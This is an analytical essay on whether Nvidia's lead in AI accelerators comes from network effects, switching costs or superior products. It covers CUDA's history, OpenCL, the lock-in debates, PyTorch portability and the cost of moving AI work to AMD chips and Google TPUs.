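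CUDA's big success in AI came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. They trained it in five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had written fast CUDA kernels for AlexNet and published them, so anyone who wanted to use his code to build on the result needed an Nvidia card.

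Nvidia then took over this work. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of neural network kernels that framework developers could call instead of writing their own. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Meta released PyTorch in 2016. According to Lattner, the two companies let their frameworks become so dependent on one supplier because their best engineers were busy with products and in-house chips, and Nvidia was offering to do the tuning. Each new generation of GPUs came with a new version of CUDA that made use of it, so the frameworks got faster with little effort from Google or Meta. Even the version of PyTorch for AMD's GPUs still uses the device name "cuda" so that existing programs will run.

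Nvidia also courted researchers with donations. Cusumano mentions that it gave several of its early AI servers, which had a list price of $129,000, to universities and to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

This history fits the view that feedback loops sustain Nvidia's lead, but it also shows that they didn't create it. In 2012 there was very little deep-learning software to lock anyone in, and CUDA was just a good way to program a cheap, fast chip. Nvidia had funded CUDA for six years without much return.

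### Why OpenCL failed

CUDA had an open competitor almost from the beginning. Apple proposed OpenCL, and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, published the first version at the end of 2008. OpenCL programs could run on GPUs from any maker that supported the standard. This gave OpenCL a larger potential network than CUDA, but it still failed.

OpenCL's performance was probably not the main reason it failed to displace CUDA. *A Comprehensive Performance Comparison of CUDA and OpenCL* (Fang, Varbanescu and Sips, 2011) compared the two on 16 benchmarks. CUDA was up to 30% faster in most of them, but the paper attributed the gap to unfair comparisons, such as different optimisations in the two versions. In a fair comparison, OpenCL performed about as well.

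However, programmers had to retune their OpenCL code for each maker's chips to make it run fast, even though the same code could run on all of them. This cancelled much of the benefit of a common language. A committee of competitors also had to agree on new OpenCL features, whereas Nvidia could design a feature into its next chip and support it in CUDA on the day of release.

Nvidia could also hold OpenCL back. Khronos published version 2.0 in 2013, but for years afterwards Nvidia's drivers fully supported only version 1.2 or earlier. Developers who wanted their programs to run on the most common GPUs had to avoid the newer features. Katz and Shapiro's point that a dominant firm can veto a common standard seems to apply here in a milder form, since Nvidia took part in the standard but had little reason to make it good.

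OpenCL's lack of libraries may have mattered most. Nvidia could justify paying for cuDNN because everyone who used it had to buy an Nvidia chip. A company that paid for an equally good OpenCL library would have helped its competitors sell their chips, and no company paid for one on a comparable scale. When the frameworks needed fast kernels, Nvidia had them ready. AMD later concentrated on ROCm, and in 2018 Apple told developers to move from OpenCL to its own language, Metal.

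OpenCL's openness and large potential audience were not enough to beat CUDA. It is harder to attribute this to network effects, because nobody gave OpenCL the sustained investment that Nvidia gave CUDA. An open platform with a wealthy sponsor might do better.

### Libraries and users

Nvidia's advantages could come from three sources, which a thought experiment can help to separate. Suppose half of Nvidia's customers disappeared, but its chips and prices stayed the same. If the remaining customers would be just as happy, they are buying a better product. They might be worse off only because Nvidia could no longer afford to develop so much software. That would be an economy of scale, and a rival with enough money could match it. If they would be worse off because outside programmers had lost interest in the platform, or because they could no longer find engineers who knew it, there is a network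 effect, which money alone may not overcome. (In practice the last two overlap, since Nvidia's own libraries are complements too.)

In its annual report, Nvidia counts over 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other software tools, and reports support for 6,000 applications. Huang put the number of public CUDA projects at a couple of hundred thousand. These are the company's own figures, and its developer counts are inconsistent. Nvidia's *20 Years of CUDA*, a post for its March 2026 conference, gives 6 million developers, while *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) gives almost twice as many eight months later. Somebody who has only used a ready-made Nvidia tool may count as a developer, so these counts are a poor guide to how many people can write a fast kernel.

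Nvidia writes many of the important libraries itself, and more than half of its engineers work on software. Huang argued that the company is willing to keep improving the software for old chips because the installed base is so large that each optimisation "benefits millions". This is mostly an economy of scale. Suppose good libraries cost $1 billion a quarter. That would be less than 1% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, but about 15% of the $6.7 billion a quarter that Huxiu reported for AMD's data-centre business. The expense would be painful for AMD, but Google could easily pay it from its large advertising profits.

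The public projects are better evidence of a network effect, at least if their developers support Nvidia first because most potential users have its chips. Measuring the strength of this effect would require knowing how many of these projects run only on Nvidia's chips, and how many of those an AI company would miss if it switched to other chips.

The answer to the second question may be "not many". The 6,000 applications include climate prediction, wind-tunnel simulation and genomics, which are no use to a company that only wants to serve a language model. A cloud provider that rents GPUs to all kinds of customers has more reason to care about them. In the earlier model, the network benefit b is probably much larger for the cloud provider's general rental business than for a specialised AI laboratory.

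### Training and hiring

Engineers want to learn the skills that employers pay for, and employers prefer tools that many engineers already know. Amba Kak and Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, whom Kirkwood quotes, argue that AI developers know CUDA better than any other software, and that using other chips takes more programming or more specialised knowledge. To keep it that way, Nvidia runs a training institute and partners with hundreds of universities and tens of thousands of start-ups. Huang joked in his speech that GeForce attracts future customers long before they can afford to pay, because their parents buy the cards.

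The labour market creates a network effect, separate from the switching cost of retraining a company's own staff. A company that has moved to a less popular chip may struggle to replace an engineer who leaves, and its remaining engineers may worry that their experience will be worth less to other employers. Both problems shrink if more companies make the same move.

How much this matters depends on how well CUDA skills transfer to other chips. AMD designed HIP to closely resemble CUDA, so a good CUDA programmer should soon be useful on an AMD chip. Programming a TPU is less familiar. The many developers who stay in PyTorch may notice little difference between chips until something goes wrong. The loop is probably strongest for the specialists who write and debug kernels, a much smaller group than 7.5 million.

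### Code that outlives the chip

A CUDA program written for one generation of Nvidia's GPUs generally runs on the next. This makes CUDA code a safer investment, and the stock of working programs grows. Nvidia made compatibility a priority from the start, and Huang counted 13 generations over 20 years.

Lattner also writes that every new generation of chips demands new optimisations and software rewrites. This is consistent with compatibility, because old code keeps running but may not run fast. One example is attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) report in *FlashAttention-3* that the previous version of their attention kernel, FlashAttention-2, used only 35% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A new version that used the H100's special features reached 75%. Anyone who kept the old code would have needed about twice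 as many chips for that step.

Each new Nvidia GPU gives rivals an opportunity. If a company has to rewrite its most important kernels for the new chip anyway, rewriting them for a rival's GPU adds less expense. But Nvidia or outside researchers usually rewrite the kernels for Nvidia's chips, and most customers just install the update.

For a customer with a lot of its own code, compatibility is a valuable product feature that also raises the cost of leaving. It creates a network effect when customers use code written by other people, who would not have written it if they had expected it to stop working in two years.

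The market for old chips may create a second network effect. Huang claimed that the price of renting Ampere GPUs was rising about six years after Nvidia first shipped them. He said this was because so many applications run on CUDA that someone can always use an old GPU. If he is right, owners of Nvidia chips benefit directly when more people use CUDA, because those people are potential renters. Lenders and cloud providers would also take this into account when comparing Nvidia chips with cheaper alternatives. However, old chips of every kind should hold their value when computing power is scarce, so comparing Ampere rents with those for equally old TPUs or AMD GPUs would test his explanation better than looking at Ampere rents alone.

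### Research and the hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the hardware and software of the day, whether or not they are better. Neural networks are her main example. Most of the essential methods existed by the end of the 1980s but only became successful once GPUs made them practical. She mentions that a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

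AI research and chip design can reinforce each other. Researchers try ideas that run well on the chips they have. The successful ideas become popular, and the chip maker designs its next chip and libraries around them. Ideas that need a different kind of chip look slow and get dropped, so there is little reason to build that chip. In Lattner's account of Nvidia, new research techniques lead to larger CUDA libraries and new hardware features, which in turn shape the research.

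It is less clear that the loop favours Nvidia over its main competitors. Today's language models are mostly transformers, which spend most of their computing time on large matrix multiplications. AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs are good at those too. Hooker's argument suggests that start-ups with very unusual chips will have trouble finding models that suit their hardware. It gives much less reason to expect this problem for AMD, whose chips are similar to Nvidia's.

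New methods benefit Nvidia in particular only if they depend on features that other chips lack, or at least reach its chips first. Lattner cites FlashAttention-3, which its developers wrote only for Nvidia's Hopper generation. He also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that wrote some of its code in PTX, a language one level below CUDA and even more specific to Nvidia. How much these examples matter depends on how long other chips take to get an equivalent. If a rival's engineers can produce their own version in a few weeks, most buyers won't care. A year's delay would last for much of a chip's time at the top of the market, and a company competing to build the best model would pay a lot to avoid it.

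The view also depends on why researchers choose Nvidia's chips. If they choose them because more people will then use and cite their work, each extra user gives other researchers more reason to choose Nvidia. If they choose them because the chips are faster or easier to program, Nvidia has a better product and would lose those researchers if a competitor built a better one.

### Chips, networking and racks

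Nvidia now sells networking equipment and complete computing systems as well as chips. A large Blackwell system combines 72 GPUs, 36 central processors, NVLink connections and liquid cooling, and Nvidia's engineers design the parts and their software together. Networking brought in over $31 billion, about a sixth of the company's $194 billion data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026. Much of the networking business came with Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020.

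Chips and networking are complements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in each training step, a cluster of chips calculates for 80 milliseconds and then spends 20 milliseconds exchanging results. A network that is twice as fast cuts the step from 100 milliseconds to 90, so the cluster does 11% more work in the same time. If the chips are also twice as fast, the step takes 60 milliseconds with the old network and 50 with the new one, a gain of 20%. Faster chips make a fast network more valuable, so a buyer of the best GPUs will pay extra for the best links.

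A buyer gets the full benefit of Nvidia's cables and switches even if it is Nvidia's only customer, so Nvidia's advantage in networking isn't a network effect in the economic sense. If Nvidia's system is faster because its engineers design all the parts together, that is a better product. A rival with good chips but weak networking is still at a disadvantage, because it has to develop good networking too or find a partner, and customers find it difficult to replace one part of the system at a time. Jackson and Hogg point out that changing suppliers can mean reconfiguring a data centre, including its power and cooling, which may be prohibitively expensive for a large installation. This switching cost applies mainly to existing data centres, and a company planning a new one is much freer to choose its supplier.

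Suppliers of data-centre equipment can add a real network effect. Nvidia publishes reference designs for whole data centres, and companies such as Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Siemens support them with power, cooling and control equipment. If these companies design for Nvidia's racks first because most orders are for them, buyers of other chips will have less choice of equipment and may have to wait longer for it. Google, Meta and Microsoft are backing an attempt by the Open Compute Project, an industry group, to agree on common standards, which would weaken this effect. Nvidia has also opened part of its system through its NVLink Fusion programme, which lets other companies connect their own processors to its network. Nvidia can therefore still sell the links when a buyer chooses another company's chip.

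### How long the lead might last

People who believe in these loops disagree about how long they will last. Kak and West expect switching costs to stay at least moderately high even after someone matches Nvidia's software. Lattner wrote in early 2025 that CUDA's dominance seemed likely to grow, but he also thinks the forces behind it are creating technical bottlenecks, which his own company hopes to exploit.

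Cusumano was more cautious. He expected Nvidia to stay at the centre of generative AI for several years, and thought AMD and Intel would need years to catch up in software, even with help from open-source developers. But he also predicted that if Nvidia's GPUs remained scarce and expensive, users would find substitutes or ways around its software. On that account, the high prices that show Nvidia's strength also give other companies an incentive to compete with it.

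## The view that the lead can be competed away

People who think the market will correct itself start from Cusumano's point that high prices push customers to look for substitutes. Most of them are economists and lawyers who are sceptical of competition authorities. They accept that Nvidia is far ahead, but think it got there by making better products and could lose its lead to anyone who makes better ones.

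Jonathan Barnett, a lawyer, writes mostly about deals between cloud companies and AI model developers in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), but he also points out that Nvidia faces competition from specialised chip designers and from giants such as Google and Amazon. He thinks the chip market is concentrated mainly because entering it costs so much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says in *Antitrust abuse threatens America’s AI dominance* (2025) that a large market share isn't illegal in itself, and that Nvidia's big customers are spending heavily on their own research, including chip design.

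Nvidia made a similar argument when news of an American antitrust inquiry broke in 2024, saying that it won on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them best. Some rivals have also played down its advantage. In December 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, called the CUDA moat "shallow and small", arguing that the whole industry wanted to get rid of it.

Some opponents of intervention agree that the network effects are strong. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, first published *Stack Wars* (2026) on the blog Truth on the Market. The essay warns regulators against treating Nvidia as an ordinary monopolist, but it describes CUDA as a standard case of network effects, in which the size of the installed base matters more than the speed of the chip, and quotes Huang's remark that "ecosystems are hard to replace". It argues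 that Nvidia's lead is useful because it gives suppliers, cloud companies and developers something to plan around, and that what matters is whether rivals can still challenge it. This view is compatible with nearly all of the case for lock-in. The arguments below are for the stronger claim that the lock-in is weak.

### QWERTY and the better product

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that its layout was a leftover from early typewriters, whose metal arms jammed when neighbouring ones struck in quick succession. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists already knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a supposedly much faster layout in 1936, but hardly anyone adopted it. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days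 of full-time work.

*Path Dependence*, an article in EH.Net's encyclopedia of economic history, lists the conditions David thought necessary for such an outcome. The parts of a system must depend on each other, a common technique must become more valuable as more people use it, and investments must be hard to reverse. AI chips meet all three conditions to some degree.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing records and found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better. The Navy had compared two groups of typists who weren't alike, and had measured them differently. It took the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but averaged the QWERTY group's speeds over the first four days and the last four. If both groups had improved by one word per minute every day for 20 days, this method would have shown a gain of 19 words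 per minute for the Dvorak group and only 16 for the QWERTY group. Dvorak himself was a naval officer at the time and may well have run the study. A more careful government trial in 1956 retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout, and they needed over 25 days of practice to regain their old speed.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if retraining had paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the savings, without waiting for other offices to do the same.

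They later turned this into a general test. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of dependence on the past, which are easy to translate into chips:

- A company keeps buying Nvidia's chips because it already has a lot of CUDA code. Its past choice still matters, but staying may be perfectly sensible.
- A company chose Nvidia years ago and now wishes it had chosen something else. It regrets the decision, but could not have known better at the time.
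- Everybody knows that another chip is better, even after paying to switch, and everybody stays with Nvidia because they can't coordinate a move.

Only the last of these is a market failure that somebody could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis call the assumptions behind it highly restrictive and implausible. They argue that if a switch would make everyone better off, someone can usually profit by organising it. The owner of the better product, for instance, can pay early users to join. Their main illustration is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax came first, but its early tapes lasted only an hour. VHS overtook it with two-hour tapes, which were long enough for most films.

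This sets a high bar for Nvidia's critics, who need to find a chip that is better after all the costs of moving and show that buyers still refuse it. Showing that customers keep coming back, or that switching is expensive, isn't enough. Nvidia had the best chip for neural networks in 2012, when there was little software to lock anyone in, and it claimed in November 2025 to be a generation ahead of the industry.

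David dismissed Liebowitz and Margolis's accounts of keyboards and video recorders as mischaracterisations. On the keyboard, they seem to have the stronger argument, at least about how much the Navy study proves. But debunking one example doesn't settle whether lock-in occurs elsewhere. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another, because trains had to run through. Much also depends on the burden of proof, which Peter Lewin treats as part of the dispute in a largely favourable review of their book. Liebowitz and Margolis want evidence of error before anyone talks of lock-in, but a competition authority that waits for that much evidence may be too late to act.

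A more important difference is that Nvidia owns CUDA and sets a price, whereas nobody owns QWERTY. The only possible harm from QWERTY was an inferior keyboard, but Nvidia's customers can be locked in to the best product on the market and still pay too much for it.

A small change to the earlier model shows this. Suppose Nvidia's chip is better than a rival's by 0.2, the network benefit is 0.8 and the switching cost is 0.3. A lone customer will stay until Nvidia's price exceeds the rival's by 1.3. Only 0.2 of that premium comes from the better chip, and the rest comes from the network benefit and the switching cost. If half the network benefit moves to software that works on both chips, the maximum premium falls to 0.9. A benchmark showing that Nvidia makes the fastest chip doesn't measure how much of its margin comes from chip quality.

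### Does the network effect belong to PyTorch?

Most AI developers work in PyTorch and rarely write CUDA code. The tutorials, published models and experienced engineers that attract the next developer may therefore belong mainly to PyTorch's network. PyTorch runs on all the main suppliers' chips, and the Linux Foundation, which doesn't sell chips, has hosted it since 2022.

A shared framework saves developers a lot of work. If there were 1,000 popular models and five kinds of chip, writing each model separately for each chip would take 5,000 versions. With a framework, developers need only 1,000 models and five backends. A shared framework also avoids the problem that left OpenCL short of good libraries, because a chip maker that pays for its own PyTorch backend, as Google and Amazon do, keeps most of the benefit.

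Hand-written kernels have tied fast code to one chip, but OpenAI's Triton has weakened that tie. Triton is a Python-like language in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of a matrix, and the compiler divides each block among the chip's cores. The compiler can produce code for AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's.

Since 2023 PyTorch has also been able to generate Triton kernels automatically. It records the operations in a model, merges neighbouring ones where possible and generates a kernel for each group. For example, if a model adds a constant to every entry of a matrix and then replaces the negative entries with zero, two separate kernels would each read the matrix from memory and write it back, while a merged kernel does so only once. AMD's customers can get this faster version without anyone having written it for AMD. Some developers have turned to other portable languages,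 such as TileLang, which DeepSeek used for kernels in its V4 model.

Competition lawyers know this idea from the Microsoft case of around 2000. As Barnett recounts, the American government argued that Netscape's browser might have challenged Windows from the software layer above it, and that Microsoft's tactics had prevented this. If developers had written programs for the browser, users would have cared less about which operating system they had. PyTorch could make CUDA matter less in the same way. The case also shows why the owner of the lower layer, in this case Nvidia, might want to interfere.

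The main weakness of the framework argument is that a model can run on a chip without running fast on it. Suppose a model takes 100 milliseconds per step on Nvidia's chip. On a rival's chip, the operations that make up 90 of those milliseconds run equally fast, but the rest have no good kernels and take ten times as long. The step now takes 90 + 100 = 190 milliseconds, so the rival's chip would have to cost about 47% less to rent per hour just to match Nvidia's cost per step.

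Finding and fixing these slow operations takes many users. A million users run far more unusual models and encounter far more obscure bugs than ten thousand do, so part of the network effect stays with the chip even if every developer writes PyTorch. Intel's experience supports this. Its Gaudi accelerators had a PyTorch backend, but in 2024 they missed a sales target of $500 million, which was tiny compared with Nvidia's sales. Gelsinger, who had thought the moat shallow, blamed the change from one generation of Gaudi to the next and problems with the software's ease of use.

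The framework argument therefore looks right about the direction of change. It is probably strongest for companies that run a few common models, because engineers can tune those once, and weakest for cloud providers and research groups whose users often try something new.

### Buyers who need nobody to follow them

Nvidia's customers are fewer and larger than the users in most textbook cases of lock-in. Arpu's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat*, a newsletter commentary, attributes roughly 60% of the company's revenue to five cloud giants and argues that the largest customers are the least locked in to CUDA. They can hire kernel programmers and design their own chips. In the earlier model, such a buyer would switch for a much smaller advantage than a lone user would.

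For the largest buyers of accelerators, the cost of maintaining software for another chip is small relative to their spending on hardware. If the work took 500 engineers at $1 million each per year, a company that spends $50 billion a year on accelerators would need to save only 1% of that to pay for them.

Large buyers may not have to leave, because a credible threat to leave should get them a better price. Small companies may benefit too, since they can rent the large buyers' in-house chips instead of designing their own, and large buyers sometimes publish their software, as OpenAI did with Triton. On this view, the five companies do work that would never be worthwhile for a small buyer, and everyone else can follow later.

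Some of the evidence for the large-buyer argument is weaker than it looks. Arpu counts DeepSeek among the companies that have escaped CUDA because it wrote some of its code in PTX, but PTX code is even harder to move to another chip than ordinary CUDA code. Writing in PTX showed that DeepSeek had very skilled engineers, but it did not make the company independent of Nvidia.

Large cloud companies also buy many of their GPUs to rent out. Amazon's engineers might be happy with Trainium, but Amazon still has to buy Nvidia's chips if its customers want them. ICLE adds that even companies able to write their own kernels value software that runs on the widest range of machines, including other clouds and older GPUs. If, hypothetically, half of the five giants' purchases were for customers who insist on CUDA, the purchases that could move to other chips would account for 30% of Nvidia's revenue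 rather than 60%.

Jackson and Hogg note that only the largest technology companies have put their own AI-specific chips to use. Being able to design their own chips gives these companies leverage over Nvidia. Whether other buyers benefit depends on how willing these companies are to sell or rent out their chips, and on whether Nvidia can charge its smaller customers more. A company with its own chip gains an advantage over smaller AI companies if they keep paying Nvidia's full price, which weakens its incentive to share the chip.

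### How computer platforms have lost their lead

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein published a history of competition between computer platforms in 1999. They defined a platform as a set of compatible components, such as IBM's System/360 and the software and equipment around it. They found that established platforms last a long time because buyers and sellers have invested in the same standards, and that direct attacks on these platforms usually fail.

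The successful challengers to the mainframe started with customers who had little use for one. Minicomputers first served scientists and engineers, and personal computers first served individuals. These customers had no mainframe programs to give up, so the new platforms could build up their own users and software without competing directly with mainframes. By around 1990, networks of small machines had become good enough to take over a lot of office work from mainframes, and IBM then made enormous losses.

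IBM had controlled nearly every part of its mainframes, but the most important parts of the PC came from different companies, an arrangement Bresnahan and Greenstein called divided technical leadership. A company that leads in one layer has the skills and the motive to compete in neighbouring layers, so leaders face more threats than they would in an industry where each firm makes everything. IBM created the PC but lost most of the profit from it to Intel and Microsoft.

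Market leaders often struggle with a change in their market even when they see it coming. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) uses IBM and Microsoft to explain why. A new business shares assets with the old one, such as the company's reputation and customer relationships, and the two may need to use them in opposite ways. IBM's PC division wanted to sell cheap machines through shops, while the rest of IBM sold expensive ones with a lot of service. Nvidia could face a similar conflict if the market moved towards cheap, simple inference chips, which would undercut its expensive general-purpose GPUs.

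Barnett's more recent examples include Nokia, whose Symbian system ran 37% of the world's mobile devices in early 2009 and 4% five years later, after Google gave Android away to other phone makers. Another is Cisco, which was the world's most valuable company in March 2000, shortly before its shares collapsed. The best example may be Nvidia itself, whose gaming cards posed no apparent threat to makers of server processors until it took the most valuable part of the data centre from Intel.

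Lists of fallen technology leaders tend to leave out those that kept their markets. Windows still runs most personal computers, and IBM still dominates mainframes. Challengers made those markets less important without winning them. A rival's best hope against Nvidia is therefore a new kind of work for which CUDA doesn't matter. Inference in data centres was the obvious candidate, but Nvidia's dominance was extending into it by mid-2026. Phones, cars and other devices outside the data centre are another possibility, and Barnett mentions Qualcomm and Hailo among the companies making chips for them.

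Displacement can also be slow. IBM's crash came more than 25 years after it launched System/360. And replacing the leader doesn't necessarily make a market competitive. Android beat Symbian and then became dominant itself.

Attempts to predict when Nvidia's dominance will start to fade have not succeeded so far. In June 2024, after reports of the American inquiry, The Information asked whether Nvidia had peaked and suggested that antitrust investigations often arrive when a company's dominance is already fading. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown enormously since then. This doesn't refute the historical pattern, since IBM also kept growing for a long time, but it does show that the pattern is little help in predicting when a decline will begin.

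### What each side expects to happen

Both sides can explain Nvidia's high market share and margins today, but they disagree about what will happen when a rival can supply a comparable chip in volume at a lower price.

| | If Nvidia leads because its products are better | If network effects hold its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the same work | Nvidia's premium shrinks for everyone as rivals catch up | The premium outlasts the technical lead, except for a few pivotal buyers |
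| Market share | Falls after a weak generation of chips | Barely moves after a weak generation, but may drop suddenly once a rival has enough users |
| Who switches | Buyers of all sizes, each when its own sums favour it | Mostly giants, while smaller buyers wait for others |
| New buyers with no old code | Choose on price and speed | Choose Nvidia even when a rival offers more for the money |

Chip prices should be compared for the same amount of work. Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip and a rival charges $20,000 for one that does 80% as much. The rival's price for the same work is $25,000, so Nvidia's premium is 20%, not 50% (ignoring electricity and other running costs). If the rival's next chip does 90% as much for the same money, that price falls to about $22,200. To keep its customers, Nvidia should then have to cut its price or improve its own chip. If it keeps them without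 doing either, they are probably staying for something other than the chip.

High margins alone are much less useful as evidence. ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* (2025), a white paper on chip manufacturing, warns against mistaking the temporary rewards of innovation for lasting market power. It cites TSMC, which pulled ahead when Intel struggled with a new manufacturing process, and argues that companies compete afresh in every generation. If accelerators worked the same way, Nvidia's margin should fall as imitators caught up. But CUDA programs carry over from each generation of accelerators to the next, and much of Nvidia's advantage carries over with them.

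The white paper also describes a second kind of profit, which comes from owning something that others can't easily copy, such as the technology of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Such profit could last for decades without any network effect. A margin that stays at 75% therefore wouldn't prove lock-in, though it would count against the claim that the margin is temporary.

The behaviour of companies with no CUDA code is a better test, because it separates network effects from switching costs. If these companies choose freely between chips while older ones stay with Nvidia, the problem is mainly switching costs, and it should matter less as the market grows. If newcomers also choose Nvidia when a rival's chip is better value, they must care about the software, engineers and future support that come with a large network.

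A sudden fall in Nvidia's share would be hard to interpret. Sceptics would take it as proof that the lead was never secure, but models of network effects also produce collapses once a rival passes its critical mass. The timing of buyers' departures would be more informative. If buyers left one by one as better offers arrived, network effects were weak. If they stayed through several better offers and then left together after one or two very large buyers had moved, network effects had been keeping them with Nvidia.

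Chip shortages can distort all of these tests, because they can keep Nvidia's premium high and push customers to rivals whether or not there is any lock-in. The sceptics also need to say when they expect the lead to disappear, since that took about five years for Symbian and more than 25 for IBM's mainframes. It would be reasonable to give the premium two or three chip generations to fall, provided rivals can supply as many chips as buyers want during that time.

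## What it costs to move AI work from one chip to another

A company that moves from Nvidia's chips to another maker's has to pay to get its programs running and then to make them run fast. Getting ordinary PyTorch programs to run had become cheap by the end of 2026. Making programs run fast is still expensive, and that cost often determines whether the move is worthwhile.

Suppose a rival's chip rents for 60% of the price of Nvidia's. If a program runs half as fast on it, the same work costs 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times as much as before. If engineers can raise the speed to 80% of Nvidia's, the work costs only 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 times as much. If the tuning costs $1 million, it pays for itself once the company would otherwise have spent more than $4 million on Nvidia's chips for that work. (These figures are invented.)

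### Converting CUDA source code

AMD's main way of supporting programs written in CUDA is to convert their source code to HIP. Much of this is renaming. A program reserves memory on an Nvidia GPU with `cudaMalloc` and on an AMD GPU with `hipMalloc`, and both commands take the same arguments. AMD supplies one tool that searches and replaces text and another that parses the program as a compiler would, which works better on complicated code. Developers can also build HIP code for Nvidia's GPUs, so a company doesn't have to maintain two versions.

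The converted program keeps the programmer's assumptions about Nvidia's hardware. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's Instinct chips use groups of 64. If the programmer wrote the number 32 into a kernel that adds up values across a group, the converted kernel may run without an error but leave half the values out of the total. A person or an AI has to rewrite passages that are in PTX or were written for the tensor cores of one Nvidia generation.

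Conversion also requires source code, which Nvidia doesn't always publish. *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten kernels that took the most time when Nvidia's inference software, TensorRT-LLM, ran one of OpenAI's open models. Nvidia distributes some of these, including attention kernels, only as machine code.

### Translation layers

A translation layer lets a program run on another chip without being changed. A CUDA program normally passes its kernels to Nvidia's driver, often as PTX. ZLUDA, an open-source project started by Andrzej Janik, takes the driver's place, translates the PTX into instructions for an AMD GPU and runs the kernel there. The user doesn't need the source code, which helps when the software's maker has no interest in supporting AMD.

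SCALE, a compiler from the British start-up Spectral Compute, turns CUDA source code, including embedded PTX, into programs for AMD's GPUs. The developer keeps one CUDA codebase and builds it with Nvidia's compiler for Nvidia's GPUs and with SCALE for AMD's.

Both approaches need substitutes for Nvidia's libraries. A call to cuBLAS has to end up in AMD's equivalent, and somebody has to write and maintain that connection for every function that programs use. ZLUDA can't translate a kernel that exists only as Nvidia machine code, since there is no PTX to start from. Nor does translation retune a kernel whose programmer chose its block sizes to fit Nvidia's on-chip memory. (Nvidia's licence terms also restrict some kinds of translation.)

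Translation also has a strategic drawback for Nvidia's rivals. Developers who rely on it keep writing CUDA, so CUDA remains the standard and Nvidia decides when it changes. AMD would sell more chips, much as Amdahl sold computers that ran IBM's software, but it would have to support every new CUDA feature. AMD funded ZLUDA's development for a time, then stopped.

### Why Google replaced PyTorch/XLA

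A good PyTorch backend reaches many more developers than a CUDA translator. Wheatley (2026), in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold on AI*, cites estimates that developers use PyTorch for more than 85% of AI applications. Google has had a PyTorch backend for its TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, since 2020, but it worked differently from PyTorch on a GPU.

PyTorch normally uses eager execution, which sends each operation to the chip as soon as Python reaches it. Developers like this because they can print a value halfway through a calculation and see which line caused an error. PyTorch/XLA was lazy by default. In an example from the *PyTorch/XLA 2.4 dev update*, a program takes the cosine of a number and then the sine of the result. PyTorch/XLA first records both operations in a graph without calculating them. When it receives a command to synchronise, the XLA compiler turns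 the whole graph into one TPU program.

A compiler that sees many operations at once can merge them and access memory less often. But it has to recompile whenever the graph changes, for instance because an input has a new size. In the TorchTPU announcement, Simpson lists other problems with PyTorch/XLA. Developers had to edit their source code to mark the parts that XLA should compile, and PyTorch/XLA was slow to support new methods of spreading work over many chips. It also lacked PyTorch's usual eager mode, although version 2.4 added an experimental one.

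*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which arose on large clusters. PyTorch/XLA required every chip to run exactly the same program, but PyTorch users often have the first process do a little extra, such as writing a log. They had to find and remove all such differences before moving to TPUs.

Moving code to another chip could break it or make it much slower. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince and colleagues (2023) selected functions from PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX according to how often they appeared in public code, and ran them on GPUs and TPUs. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely. About 81% of the PyTorch functions they could compare took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. But about 92% of the functions from JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU.

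Timing functions one at a time puts a TPU at a disadvantage, because its compiler gains speed by merging them. A whole model would probably have slowed down less than the individual functions did. Even so, a PyTorch user in 2023 had good reason to stay with Nvidia, whatever the price of a TPU.

### TorchTPU

Google began work on TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and released it as open source in October 2026. By then, some of Google Cloud's largest customers were using it, and PyTorch's documentation already listed TorchTPU as the planned replacement for PyTorch/XLA. TorchTPU uses the interface that PyTorch reserves for outside devices, so a tensor on a TPU is an ordinary PyTorch tensor. To move a model, the developer changes `model.to("cuda")` to `model.to("tpu")`.

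Basile and colleagues describe three eager modes. Debug Eager sends one operation to the TPU and waits for it to finish, which is slow but makes errors easy to find. Strict Eager also sends operations one at a time but lets Python continue while the TPU works, as PyTorch does on a GPU. Fused Eager merges neighbouring operations before sending them. Basile and colleagues report that it is 50% to over 100% faster than Strict Eager, so a job that takes an hour in Strict Eager would take 40 minutes or less.

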